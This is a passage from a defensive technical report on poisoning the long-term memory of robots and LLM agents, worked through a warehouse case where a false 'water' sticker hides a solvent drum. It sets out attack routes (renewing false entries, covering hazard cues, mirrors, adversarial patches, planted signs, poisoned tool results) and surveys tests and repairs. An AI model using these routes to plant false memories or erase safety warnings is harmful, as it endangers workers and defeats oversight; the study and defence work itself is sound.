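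Deletion probably accounts for little of this improvement. On recorded data, DynaMem located 70.6% of objects correctly with deletion and 67.8% without it. Removing a second detector that confirms the object is in the stored image lowered the rate more, to 59.2%. The rest of the gain over the static map presumably comes from adding new sightings and searching for objects that are not where the robot expects.

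The rule can delete the record of a drum that is gone, but it can't correct the label on a drum that is still there, because the space remains occupied. It would also miss the solvent spill, because DynaMem treats everything lower than 0.2 m as drivable floor and so never marks a puddle as an obstacle.

DynaMem also uses age without deleting anything. When the robot explores, it can prioritize the places it has gone longest without seeing. A robot with spare time between jobs could then recheck a bay with an old "clear" label before anyone needed it.

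None of these experiments ran for months in one building. Giberna and colleagues still list the lifelong upkeep of large maps as an open problem.

### Events that should end an entry

A shift change or a new rule can make an entry false, however recently the robot stored it. The simplest case is a new statement that directly replaces an old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) presents MemStrata, a memory for text agents that stores facts as subject, relation and value. If "loading bay – status – clear" is in force and "loading bay – status – solvent spill" arrives, MemStrata gives the first an end date and uses only the second.

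Yadav, who develops MemStrata, tested it on changes such as a renamed function or a new software version. A plain retrieval system that had to answer gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions, compared with 0% to 3% for MemStrata. The tests were small and easy to parse, with 20 to 30 scenarios of each kind and facts that followed a template. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) applies the same rule to bug fixes from real projects, which are still very different from speech in a warehouse.

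*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that preferring recent memories doesn't establish when a fact was true. It recommends recording both the period when the fact held in the world and the period when the memory contained it. After an attack, the second period would also help identify the jobs that ran while the false entry was in the store.

MemStrata gives priority to the most recent statement, like the guard that keeps the newer of two conflicting rules. A robot using MemStrata would also need to check whether the speaker is allowed to remove a warning.

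Other events invalidate an entry only by implication. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle this in 400 scenarios built around long conversations between a user and an assistant. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. Each scenario has three questions, which test whether the model recognises that the old fact no longer holds, rejects a request that assumes it does, and acts on the change without a reminder. The best model answered 55.2% correctly. Models often found the new information but didn't act on it.

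The warehouse equivalent might be a message saying that contractors replaced the racking in aisle 4 this morning. The robot should then expire the stored positions of everything on the old racks, and perhaps the rule about escorts, even though the message mentions none of them. Newer models may do better than those in *STALE*, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it would be safer to link entries to events in advance. For example, "loading bay clear" could expire whenever the dock door opens, though this approach covers only the events that someone thought of.

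### How often the robot uses a poisoned entry

Suppose the robot uses a false "clear" twice a day, and the attacker does nothing further after planting it.

| Policy | Average uses | Maximum uses |
|---|---|---|
| One-day lifetime | 2 | 2 |
| 30-day lifetime | 60 | 60 |
| No expiry, with a weekly check that catches the error half the time | 28 | No limit |
| 30-day lifetime and the same weekly check | 26.5 | 60 |

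The figure for the weekly check comes from

average uses = uses per day × days between checks ÷ chance of catching the error = 2 × 7 ÷ 0.5 = 28

On this calculation, a mediocre weekly check is better on average than a 30-day lifetime. Adding the lifetime to the check barely changes the average, but it removes the one poisoned entry in 16 that survives the first four checks and would otherwise stay in use.

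The figure of 28 also assumes that each check is an independent attempt, but a check that misses a false entry this week may well miss it next week for the same reason. If the check always catches half of all false entries and never catches the other half, the average number of uses has no limit without expiry. With a 30-day lifetime, the average is 37, because half the entries last for 14 uses and half for 60. The lifetime therefore helps most with false entries that the check can't catch.

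A short lifetime also means the robot has to renew entries more often. If it stores 3,000 true entries, it has to renew all of them every day if they last one day, but only about 100 a day if they last 30 days. When it can't keep up, it loses true entries. Canh and colleagues call this premature pruning and measure it separately from staleness, because reducing one tends to increase the other.

### An attacker can renew an entry

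Most robots would restart an entry's expiry timer whenever they saw the object again, since otherwise they would keep forgetting things in plain view. This lets an attacker keep a false entry from expiring. If the "water" sticker stays on the drum for 90 days and the robot passes it daily, even a one-day lifetime allows 180 uses, plus up to two more after someone removes the sticker. With a 30-day lifetime, the attacker need only show the robot the sticker once every 30 days. In VLM-DEWM, one sighting cancels as many as 44 misses.

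A system that learns how long entries should last may keep the false entry even longer. In HiPer, each sighting of an object in the same place raises the estimated chance that it will stay there. With Canh and colleagues' example settings, a mug expected to stay two days starts with a 61% chance of remaining for another day. By their formula, 30 daily sightings raise this to about 80%. That is sensible for mugs, but a memory that applied the same method to labels would take longer to drop a false one the longer the sticker stayed up.

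A partial remedy is to renew only what the new observation supports. Seeing the drum confirms its position but gives no new evidence about the liquid inside. The record of its contents could have a separate deadline that only a different source, such as the stock database or a member of staff, can extend. The robot's own summary shouldn't renew the entry it came from. An attacker who controls the second source could still renew the entry. None of the studies of lifetimes and decay included an attacker.

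### Why warnings should outlast permissions

When "loading bay clear" expires, the robot goes back to treating the bay with caution. But it could lose its protection if "solvent here" expires, because the safety filter may have no other record of the spill.

One lifetime can't suit both. Suppose that driving into solvent costs as much as 100 detours. The robot should then cross the bay only if the chance of solvent is below 1%. Assume also that both kinds of entry stay true for 30 days on average, and that the robot gets no new evidence:

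- "Clear" is safe to use while e^(−t/30) is above 99%, which is about 7 hours.
- "Solvent here" must stay in force until e^(−t/30) falls below 1%, which takes about 138 days.

A shared lifetime of 21 days would be too long for a "clear" label and too short for a spill warning. Just before the 21 days ended, the robot would still rely on a "clear" with almost a 50% chance of being out of date, and just afterward it would drive into a bay with almost a 50% chance of still containing solvent. Real spills rarely last a month. If they lasted one day on average, the warning could lapse after 4.6 days, which is still far longer than a "clear" should last.

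If warnings expire, an attacker can also remove one without writing to the memory. In a system that counts every missed detection toward expiry, even when something blocks the view, someone could park a pallet in front of the hazard sign and wait. Under VLM-DEWM's rule, the sign's entry would be archived after 45 scans.

One objection to keeping warnings forever is that they will eventually stop the robot. Some are false from the start, and an attacker can add more false ones. If one false warning enters the map each week, the map will hold 52 after a year if warnings never expire, but only about 20 at any time if each expires after 138 days. One forbidden region usually causes only a short detour, but 20 could close most routes. Staff might then delete warnings in bulk, including true ones.

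This is a good reason to review warnings, but it doesn't justify deleting them automatically. A warning that reaches its deadline can stay in force while the robot asks staff to confirm or lift it. If staff deal with each one within a week, the same flow of false warnings leaves only about one in the map at a time. These reviews take staff time, and an attacker could waste a lot of it by planting many false hazards. The robot could handle some reviews itself by looking from a safe distance, if its sensors can detect the hazard.

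Rules can follow the same pattern. A permission to enter aisle 4 without an escort can have an end date, after which the stricter rule applies again. A prohibition should last until someone with authority withdraws it. As with soft revocation, an end date works only if the software checks it every time the planner reads the rule.

Expiry times are harder to set for labels, because a label's effect depends on the task. The software could keep the label in the map and decide each time a task uses it whether it is recent enough. A month-old "water" label may be good enough for counting drums, but the robot should confirm the contents before stacking the drum beside a heater.

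## Can a fresh look correct a false memory?

A fresh look can correct a false entry if the truth is visible and the robot's vision model recognises it. Each condition often fails. A camera cannot see inside a sealed drum, and in a test on a real robot the vision model missed a third of the objects that a person could see in the same images. An attacker can also interfere with the fresh look. The frozen-lake audits by Sun and Zhang avoided these problems because the models always received a complete and correct view.

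### Five steps

*Re-verification* means checking a stored entry against a new observation before relying on it. The robot has to:

1. choose which entries to check
2. reach a viewpoint from which the answer is visible
3. put a question to its detector or vision-language model
4. combine the answers from several questions or views
5. keep the entry, suspend it or replace it

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel et al., 2026) presents VAP-TAMP, which checks each action's conditions as the robot works. *PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong et al., 2026) describes a scene graph that plans its own inspections.

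| Step | VAP-TAMP | PBD-AG |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The conditions of the current action | The least certain piece of furniture, with a small preference for nearby ones |
| Reach | The vision-language model suggests a direction, such as "left" or "closer" | The software picks a reachable spot about 0.9 m away with a clear line of sight |
| Query | Five wordings of one yes-or-no question about one image | A detector searches the image for expected kinds of objects |
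| Combine | Majority vote, then a check that the view was good enough | Sightings raise the estimated chance that an object exists, and misses in clear view lower it |
| Decide | Correct the scene graph and plan again | Remove the object from the current graph after at least three such misses |

### VAP-TAMP checks before and after each action

In VAP-TAMP, every action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which should be true afterwards. To grasp a cup, for example, the robot must have the cup in view and its hand empty. If the five answers to a question disagree, or the model rates the view as inadequate, the robot moves in the suggested direction and repeats the question, up to a set number of viewpoints. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) includes this repositioning in the plan, so the robot runs a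 check only once a language model predicts that the robot is well placed to get a reliable answer.

Oloo and colleagues tested VAP-TAMP on a real mobile robot with an arm, in 100 trials of four household tasks such as fetching a cup and cutting a lemon. Something unexpected happened in 72 of them. VAP-TAMP completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which also uses a vision-language model to handle surprises but does not seek better views. A third system, which plans tasks but not movements, completed 69%.

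In a separate simulation, the robot completed 66.5% of tasks with checks both before and after each action, 53.0% with only the checks after, and 41.5% with only the checks before. Most of the simulated faults were failed actions, including half of all grasps, and the robot can see such failures only afterwards. The check before an action would matter more against a poisoned entry, because by the time of the later check the drum would already be beside the heater.

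VAP-TAMP checks only the conditions written into an action's definition. For putting an object down, those conditions are that the robot is holding it and can see the destination. The warehouse robot could confirm both and still put a drum of solvent next to a heater. To prevent this, an engineer would have to add the condition "the drum does not contain anything flammable", and the robot would need a way to check it.

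### PBD-AG counts only misses in clear view

PBD-AG ranks shelves, tables and other fixtures by how uncertain it is about them. The type of fixture counts for 30% of the uncertainty score and the age of the evidence for only 10%. A fixture also leaves the queue once the robot has inspected it closely. The published system therefore wouldn't regularly revisit old entries. Even if someone added such visits, a false label that the robot has read clearly many times would probably rank low.

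PBD-AG's treatment of failed looks is more useful for re-verification. A miss counts against an object only if the object's stored position is within the camera's range and view and nothing closer blocks it. Each sighting adds 1.0 to the log odds that the object exists, and each miss in clear view subtracts 0.7. The software removes the object once it has at least three such misses and the probability that it exists is 12% or less. An object that starts at 72%, the minimum for entering the published graph, would need five misses. The removed object's record stays in memory, so the object can recover its old identity if the robot sees it again.

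Bao and colleagues tested this on three simulated sequences in a hotel suite, with 12 changes in which objects appeared, moved or disappeared. PBD-AG detected 11 of the changes and wrongly treated a present object as absent at 1.4% of the relevant checkpoints. Without the visibility test, it detected only 6 changes and that error rate rose to 26.2%. An update rule modelled on DynaMem detected 8, with an error rate of 3.4%.

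Every method in this comparison received the same observations, so the results measure how well PBD-AG weighs evidence, not how well it chooses viewpoints. Bao and colleagues also ran the system on physical robots but report no measurements from those runs. The visibility test shows that the camera had a clear view of the object, but the detector could still fail to recognise it.

### The chair that the robot could not recognise

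In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) measured how often a real robot fails to recognise objects it remembers. They used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in one indoor workspace. The robot had four fixed cameras and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The software accepted a sighting only if the model reported the target as visible with at least 85% confidence, low ambiguity and direct visual evidence.

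The team photographed four targets from 16 positions each, which gave 256 images. A person could see the target in 63 of them. The robot's model found it in 42 and missed it in 21, and it never reported a target in the other 193 images. The misses were very uneven:

| Target | Images in which a person could see it | Missed by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blue office chair | 15 | 10 |
| Red stool | 16 | 10 |
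| Orange traffic cone | 16 | 0 |
| Person | 16 | 1 |

The model missed 28.6% of targets even when the view was clear. Paraphrasing the question changed none of its decisions on the 63 images, which suggests that VAP-TAMP's five wordings may add little, although VAP-TAMP uses a different model. Asking for a broader category, such as "chair" instead of "blue office chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses but also made the model accept a different chair in one image.

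Next, Shrote and colleagues tested whether looking again helps. They chose eight viewpoints from which a person could see the target: three for the chair, three for the stool and two for the cone. Spot left and returned to each one six times. Pairs of consecutive looks from the same viewpoint gave the same answer in 36 of 40 cases, or 90%. The next look was a miss 87.0% of the time after a miss, but only 5.9% of the time after a successful look.

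The team then removed the objects and sent Spot back to the same places. The model correctly reported no target in all 48 looks. But while the chair was still there, the robot had also recorded six misses in a row from each of its three viewpoints. Its records were therefore the same whether the chair was present or removed, so no rule using only those records could tell the two cases apart.

Shrote and colleagues tried several rules on the recorded looks:

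| Rule for rejecting a memory | Memories kept when the object was present | Memories rejected when it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| After one to three misses | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| After four or five misses | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| After six misses | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PBD-AG's approach, starting at 90% confidence | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PBD-AG's approach, starting at 95% confidence | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The last two rows come from a simplified version of PBD-AG's rule, not the complete system. Depending on a small difference in starting confidence, the rule either lost three good memories or kept all the bad ones.

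Counting only misses from clearly different positions did not help with the chair either. In 48 replayed sequences with the object present, that rule wrongly rejected 18 memories, all involving the chair. Showing the model an earlier photograph of the chair beside the current view did not fix any of the cases tested.

### What six misses prove

Across the eight viewpoints, the model missed a present object in 54.2% of looks. If each look were independent, the chance of six misses in a row would be

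0.542⁶ ≈ 2.5%

But a miss made the next miss much more likely. If each look depends only on the one before, the chance is

0.542 × 0.870⁵ ≈ 27%

Six misses of an object that is present are therefore about eleven times as likely as they would be if the looks were independent. Velez and colleagues had already warned that repeated looks from similar positions add little new information.

Whether a robot treats repeated misses as independent can reverse its conclusion. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that a chair is still in place, and its detector always reports a miss when the chair is gone. After six misses, assuming independence leaves less than a 20% chance that the chair is there, so the robot would probably remove the entry. Accounting for dependence between the misses leaves about a 71% chance. If the detector can never recognise that chair from that spot, the misses provide no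 evidence and the chance stays at 90%.

The recorded data fit this last possibility at least as well. Three of the eight viewpoints gave six misses in a row, and all three were of the chair. The study can't show whether one miss leads to the next or whether the model has lasting blind spots. More looks would eventually end a run of misses in the first case but would be useless in the second.

Shrote and colleagues chose the eight viewpoints by hand, so 54.2% and 27% are not estimates for other robots or buildings. In the larger set of images, the miss rate was 33.3%, and the cone was never missed. A warehouse owner would need to measure the miss rate for each important kind of object over several visits to each viewpoint.

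### Suspending a memory without deleting it

Because the robot can't always tell whether an object has gone, Shrote and colleagues have it decide only whether the memory should still guide navigation. Each memory is in one of three states:

- **Active:** the robot may travel straight to the remembered place.
- **Suspect:** one failed check has withdrawn that permission.
- **Dormant:** a failed check from a clearly different position has added to the evidence against the memory.

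Two misses count as one if the robot stood within 0.15 m of the same spot and faced within 7.5° of the same direction. A new viewpoint counts separately only if it is at least 0.5 m away or differs by at least 20° in heading. In the last two states, the robot searches elsewhere but keeps the memory and its photographs. One confirmed sighting makes the memory active again.

The team tested this by removing the stool, letting the robot fail to find it once, and then asking for it from three starting points. A comparison system that forgot the failed visit chose the stool's old location all three times. The new system never chose it and picked unexplored areas to search instead.

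All three cases shared the same failed visit, and each ended as soon as the robot chose a destination. The test therefore shows that the rule changes the robot's choice, but not that the robot finds things faster. In another trial, the team put the stool back and the robot recognised it on the way to the remembered place. This created a new active memory but did not test whether a dormant one would recover.

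*HSGNav* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests in simulated homes. When the robot returns to a remembered place, it compares new views with the old photograph and judges the target present, misidentified or absent. If the new views contradict the stored description, the software stops using that description but keeps the photograph. These judgements were right in 86.8% of 212 checks on small objects. When the system wrongly rejected a description, later views restored a usable one in 93.3% of cases.

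Withdrawing rejected descriptions mattered more as changes accumulated. After an object's first move, the robot found it 82.4% of the time whether or not the software had withdrawn them. After the third move, the robot found it 78.4% of the time if the software had withdrawn them and 60.8% if it had not. None of these moves was an attempt to deceive the robot.

Wrongly suspending a memory slows a search robot, but it can remove a constraint from a safety filter. If the warehouse robot fails to see the cones around a solvent spill and suspends their entry, it may drive through the spill even though the entry is still in the store. As with expiry, a failed look should therefore suspend a permission, such as "loading bay clear", but leave a warning in force until someone has checked it.

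### When the attacker controls the view

A fresh look works best when the attacker has left and taken the false evidence away. If someone removes the false "water" sticker, the robot can read the original solvent label and correct the entry, provided the rules described earlier for combining sightings allow it.

If the sticker is still there, a fresh look confirms the false entry. VAP-TAMP would ask five questions about one image of the sticker and probably get five matching answers. The model would then check whether the view was good enough, and a sharp, well-lit one should pass. Moving closer would only make the false word easier to read. The Spot rule has a similar weakness, because one confirmed sighting restores a suspended memory.

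An attacker can also use the check to erase a true warning. Suppose the map correctly marks the spill and its cones, and someone throws a sheet over the cones. PBD-AG's visibility test might detect that the sheet is blocking the view, but only if the depth camera measures the sheet as more than 15 cm in front of the cones' mapped position. A sheet lying directly on the cones might not meet that threshold, so the robot would record a clear view with no cones in it.

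A mirror could be harder to detect. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary mirrors near a test vehicle to redirect the beams of its lidar, a laser range sensor. One attack hides a traffic cone by making the space around it look open. The experiments used a car's lidar, not an indoor robot's camera, but a system that treats a distant depth reading as proof of a clear view could count the failure to detect the cone as good evidence that it has gone. DynaMem, which deletes any stored object that the camera appears to see through, might make the same mistake.

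Printed patterns can hide a target without covering most of it. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, designed a patch for each of 11 vision models and placed it digitally on photographs of people. They counted a success only if the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. The patches succeeded in 9.2% to 57.7% of cases against the five compact vision-language models. The attacker needed full access to each model, and the team did not print the patches or test them on hazards.

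How a model fails also matters. Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model related to the one on Spot, failed in 20.1% of cases. Even then, it always returned a well-formed box, usually in a place that matched neither the person nor the patch. A robot that trusted the box might record that a hazard had moved and then mark its actual location as clear.

This is another reason not to treat a missing sign as proof of safety. To lift the warning, the robot would need positive evidence that the floor is clean, such as a record from the cleaning team or a reading from a sensor that can detect solvent.

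### A different viewpoint, a second sensor or a person

A robot can usually change its viewpoint without extra equipment. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested changes of viewpoint as a defense against patches designed to make face recognition accept the wrong person. Moving the simulated camera at random and combining the views reduced the success rate of ordinary patches from about 100% to between 4% and 8%. With the same random movement, patches built to work from several angles still succeeded 76.8% of the time. A system trained to choose its movements and merge the views reduced that rate to about 7%.

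The same method also worked against patches that hid vehicles in a driving simulator. The patches cut the undefended detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 81.0% to between 28% and 39%, but with the defence it stayed at about 82%.

These results suggest that a fresh look can help with cones and other objects with a recognisable shape, because some views show enough of the real object to outweigh the patch. It is less likely to help with the drum, which looks the same from every side whether it holds water or solvent. On Spot, viewing the chair from different positions also failed to correct the error, though the team did not train the robot to look for better positions.

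A second sensor helps if it measures something relevant that the attacker has not falsified. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the robot's position as seen by the camera with readings from the robot's own joint sensors. A printed patch reduced a real robot's success at moving a toy duck into a bowl from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20. The check detected all 20 attacks and let the robot complete 16 of the trials. But joint sensors can't detect a drum or a spill, so this method can show that the camera is unreliable but not whether a stored label is true.

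*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) checks objects in the scene by building one scene graph from a camera and another from lidar, then looking for contradictions between them. Its case studies show that this can expose an object whose lidar position an attacker has shifted, but they don't give a general detection rate.

An attacker may be able to fool a camera and a lidar at the same time. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed 3D-printed objects that self-driving software failed to detect even when it combined the two sensors, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a single type of object designed to fool lidar, camera and radar. An attacker may also compromise the sensor itself. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies malicious software inside a lidar and recommends protecting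 the sensor's software first and comparing sensors as a secondary defence.

If a warehouse robot kept a warning only when every sensor confirmed it, an attacker could remove the warning by blinding one sensor. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) points out that a camera's failure to confirm a thermal reading at night is not evidence that the reading is false. The robot should keep a warning that either the camera or the thermal sensor supports, but should require support from both before accepting a permission to enter a dangerous area.

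There is little evidence on human checks. A person could see the target in all 21 images that Spot's model misread, which suggests that sending a photograph to a staff member could resolve some of the robot's uncertainty. The result doesn't measure how accurate people are, because Shrote and colleagues used human judgement to decide which targets were visible.

A person looking at a photograph of the false sticker would have little reason to doubt it. Someone who filled the drum or could check the stock database would be much more useful, because they have information the image lacks. None of these studies tested people checking a poisoned robot memory, so nobody knows how many false entries they would catch or how careful they would remain after hundreds of requests. A warehouse could ask people to check entries only before actions that would do serious harm if the entry were wrong.

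### Looking cannot verify a rule

In its tests, VAP-TAMP checked only physical conditions, such as whether a hand is empty or a container is open. A camera can also show whether someone is escorting the robot, but it can't show whether the robot has permission to enter aisle 4 alone.

A sign at the entrance does not solve this, because it is only a claim by whoever put it there. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that text placed in a scene can change how a vision-language model answers a question or plans a route. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. Still, if a robot confirmed its rules by reading signs, anyone who could put up a sign could change them. The robot could reasonably obey an unexpected "no entry" sign until it had asked someone, but a sign that grants permission should not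 override a stored prohibition.

To verify a rule, the robot has to consult the person or system with authority over the rule, and check that the answer is current and applies to this site. For the escort rule, it has to consult the site manager or a protected list of rules that the manager keeps up to date.

Many zones combine a rule with a physical fact. The memory entry "loading bay clear" may mean both that the floor is free of solvent and that staff allow robots in. A camera image of goods or a spill can show that the entry is wrong. An image of an empty, dry floor supports only the physical fact, so the robot still has to find out whether it is allowed in.

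## How can a robot's memory be tested, and repaired after an attack?

A memory test has to cover many jobs, because a false entry may have no effect during the job when the robot stores it. If the robot reads the false "water" label on Monday and nobody asks it to move the drum until the following week, a test that ends on Monday would miss the error.

Suppose one job in ten depends on what the drum contains, and the robot acts on the false label in half of those jobs. A one-job test then has a 5% chance of exposing the problem, and a 30-job test has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) if the jobs are independent.

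The same gap appears in software agents. In one set of runs in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19.35% of the sessions where it first encountered the attacker's text. In 70.97% of runs, it did so in at least one later session. Similarly, defences can look better than they are when they are tested only against single-step attacks. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 28 simulated environments against attacks spread over many steps, and found that defences built for single-step attacks often failed.

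### A test for the warehouse robot

A multi-session test could work like this:

1. Start with a robot that already has several weeks of true entries.
2. Plant one false entry by a realistic route, such as a "water" sticker on the solvent drum, and let the robot drive past.
3. Remove the sticker, so that any later mistake about the drum comes from memory.
4. Give the robot 30 ordinary jobs. Most should have nothing to do with the drum, a few should take the robot past it, and a few should depend on its contents.
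5. After each job, record whether the false entry is still in the store, whether the planner received it, whether the robot acted on it, and whether anything corrected it. Compare the safety filter's constraints with those of a robot that never saw the sticker.

The first step matters because an empty memory makes attacks look easier. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that looks up health records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts when the memory was empty, but in 6.67% when it already held six true records, two of them about the targeted patient.

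The main results are the number of jobs before the first harmful action and the number before the correction. If 30 jobs pass without a correction, the tester should record "more than 30", since leaving those runs out would make the memory seem to recover faster than it does. The tester should also repeat the whole sequence many times, because even if a robot makes no harmful mistake in 30 repeats, the true share of sequences with a harmful mistake could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

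The tester also needs runs without an attack:

| Run | What happens to the drum | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | The sticker goes up, the robot sees it, and the sticker comes down | The robot soon returns to "solvent" |
| Clean | Nothing | The robot keeps "solvent" and its other true entries |
| Innocent change | Staff clean the drum, fill it with water and relabel it | The robot soon accepts "water" |

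A defence that rejects every new label would pass the first two runs and fail the third. A memory in which the newest sighting always overrides earlier ones could pass all three if the robot drives past the drum again before a job depends on it. The order of the jobs should therefore vary between runs.

The clean run shows how many true entries a defence discards. If the robot has 3,000 true entries and one poisoned one, a filter that discards 1% of true entries loses about 30 of them to remove the poisoned one. Lost hazards need a separate count, because forgetting a spill is worse than forgetting where a mug is.

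*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes After-DeleteBench, a benchmark that tests deletion by comparing agents that stored and then deleted information with agents that never encountered it. If the two groups behave differently, the deletion was incomplete.

### MemoryDojo

MemoryDojo, from November 2026, is the closest existing design, though it tests text agents, not robots. It links ordinary tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, whereas MPBench, from Dash and colleagues, checks a single later session. Each session starts with an empty conversation. The software retrieves memories that seem relevant, the agent does the task, and the memory system then stores its own version of what happened. The attacker's text appears only once, in a tool call's result, and the ordinary tasks that follow correspond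 to a robot's work after the sticker is taken down.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. The table shows results for sequences within one kind of work. GPT-5.6-Luna was the agent, and another model had refined the attack text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that read it | Later sessions that acted on it | Runs with at least one later success |
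|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 44.01% | 70.97% |
| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 29.76% | 66.67% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 46.26% | 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 21.02% | 39.78% |
| Graphiti | 100.00% | 30.61% | 9.31% | 30.11% |

Graphiti stored the text in every run but usually didn't return it, because its searches return short facts extracted from a session rather than the session itself. A test that inspected only the store would have ranked Graphiti worst of the five.

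In sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the attack affected a smaller share of sessions over time in four of the systems. In Letta, the share stayed at about 15%, even after more than 30 sessions. Letta always keeps a block of core memory in the agent's context, so its result is the most relevant to robots such as MessyMem that load their whole memory for every task.

But when Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations, the attack on Letta never succeeded in a later session, while the attack on Memora still worked at least once in 45.16% of runs. The ranking of memory systems therefore depends on what they already contain, which is another reason to test a robot with a realistic map.

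MemoryDojo does not measure how quickly an agent corrects a false memory, and its agents can't go back and look at a drum. Yang and colleagues also leave testing defences to future work.

### What defences cost in usefulness

Sunil and colleagues' January study shows why a low attack rate is not enough. Their defence gives each candidate memory a trust score and stores only those that score high enough. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, which kept the poison out but left the agent with no long-term memory to use. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0, because the model treated confident claims as safe. Both models are old, and Sunil and colleagues ran each set-up once, so the exact numbers matter less than the two opposite failures.

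In a July study, *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found a much better balance. They sent false information by email and calendar invitation to five kinds of agent with memory. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the attacks, and the attacks changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

The strictest version of their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each candidate memory on seven points, including its source and its potential for harm. A second model looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. When the agent later retrieves a memory, another check can withhold it. Together, these checks reduced average attack success to below 12% with three of the four language models, and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B.

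To measure how much the defence impaired normal performance, Torres and colleagues simulated a five-day working week in which some deadlines and meetings changed, then tested whether the agents could recall the details and carry out tasks. With most models, the main answer score for an agent using A-MEM fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging because the test included legitimate changes. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence or try to get around it.

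Filtering may remove more useful memories from a robot than from an office assistant. AM-Sentry can treat an instruction from an unknown sender as suspicious, and an office assistant loses little by ignoring it. But most of a robot's memory consists of ordinary sightings, and the false "water" label looks like one of them. A filter strict enough to reject it might also reject many true labels.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain on a robot?

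No published experiment appears to have run a complete test of an attack on a robot's memory. Such a test would involve planting something false in the scene, letting the robot store it, later giving the robot a separate task, and showing that the stored entry had changed a safety constraint.

The household sticker study by Iranmanesh and Liu comes closest, but it covered only one episode and did not include a safety constraint. Liu and colleagues' attack on scene descriptions did not go through the camera or the map.

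*EnvTrap* (2026) demonstrates an attack, in simulation and on real robots, in which the attacker rearranges objects before a task so that a normal instruction leads to a hazardous action. The danger comes from the current layout, not an old memory. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses images to plant false entries in the long-term memory of AI agents, but does not demonstrate the attack on a robot.

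There is therefore some evidence for each link, but nobody has measured how often an attack gets through all of them on one machine. Multiplying rates from these studies would not give a usable estimate, because the studies used different software and defined success differently.

*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) presents a robot memory suitable for testing. The robot remembers a power strip near a plant, and its planner moves the plant away before watering it. A tester could disguise the power strip while the robot builds its map, remove the disguise, and several jobs later ask the robot to water the plant.

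### Why deleting the drum's label is not enough

Suppose staff find out three weeks after the sticker came down that the drum labelled "water" contains solvent. By then, the robot has filled the floor scrubber from the drum, saved a lesson recommending it, and stacked it beside the heater. The robot has also found a real solvent spill, unrelated to the attack, in the loading bay.

| Entry now in memory | If staff delete only the label | If staff restore the map from before the attack | If staff trace and repair |
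|---|---|---|---|
| The drum contains "water" | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The scrubber's tank contains "water" | Stays, and is false | Gone, with the record that the robot filled the tank | Suspended until someone tests the tank |
| "Fill the scrubber from this drum" | Stays | Gone | Suspended |
| The drum is beside the heater | Stays, and is true | Replaced by the old position, which is now false | Stays |
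| Solvent spill in the loading bay | Stays, and is true | Lost | Stays |

Restoring the old map removes every false entry the sticker caused, but it sends the robot back into the spill. It also hides some of the damage, because nothing in the old map would prompt anyone to test the scrubber.

Copies of the poison are common in practice. In MemoryDojo's refined attacks, depending on the memory system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that read the poison received a version that the system had created after the original.

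### Five steps of repair

Staff should stop the robot from adding labels, lessons and permissions to its main memory, and from sharing its map with other robots. They should also save a copy of the memory as evidence. A complete freeze would also keep the robot from recording new hazards, so it should save warnings to a separate temporary list that the safety filter still reads.

**Find the bad entry.** Most research on repair assumes that someone has already done this. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven clean-up methods on a memory with 30 poisoned entries, scored as follows:

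score = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both scored 0. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, but this would miss the sticker if the robot counts its own camera as a trusted source.

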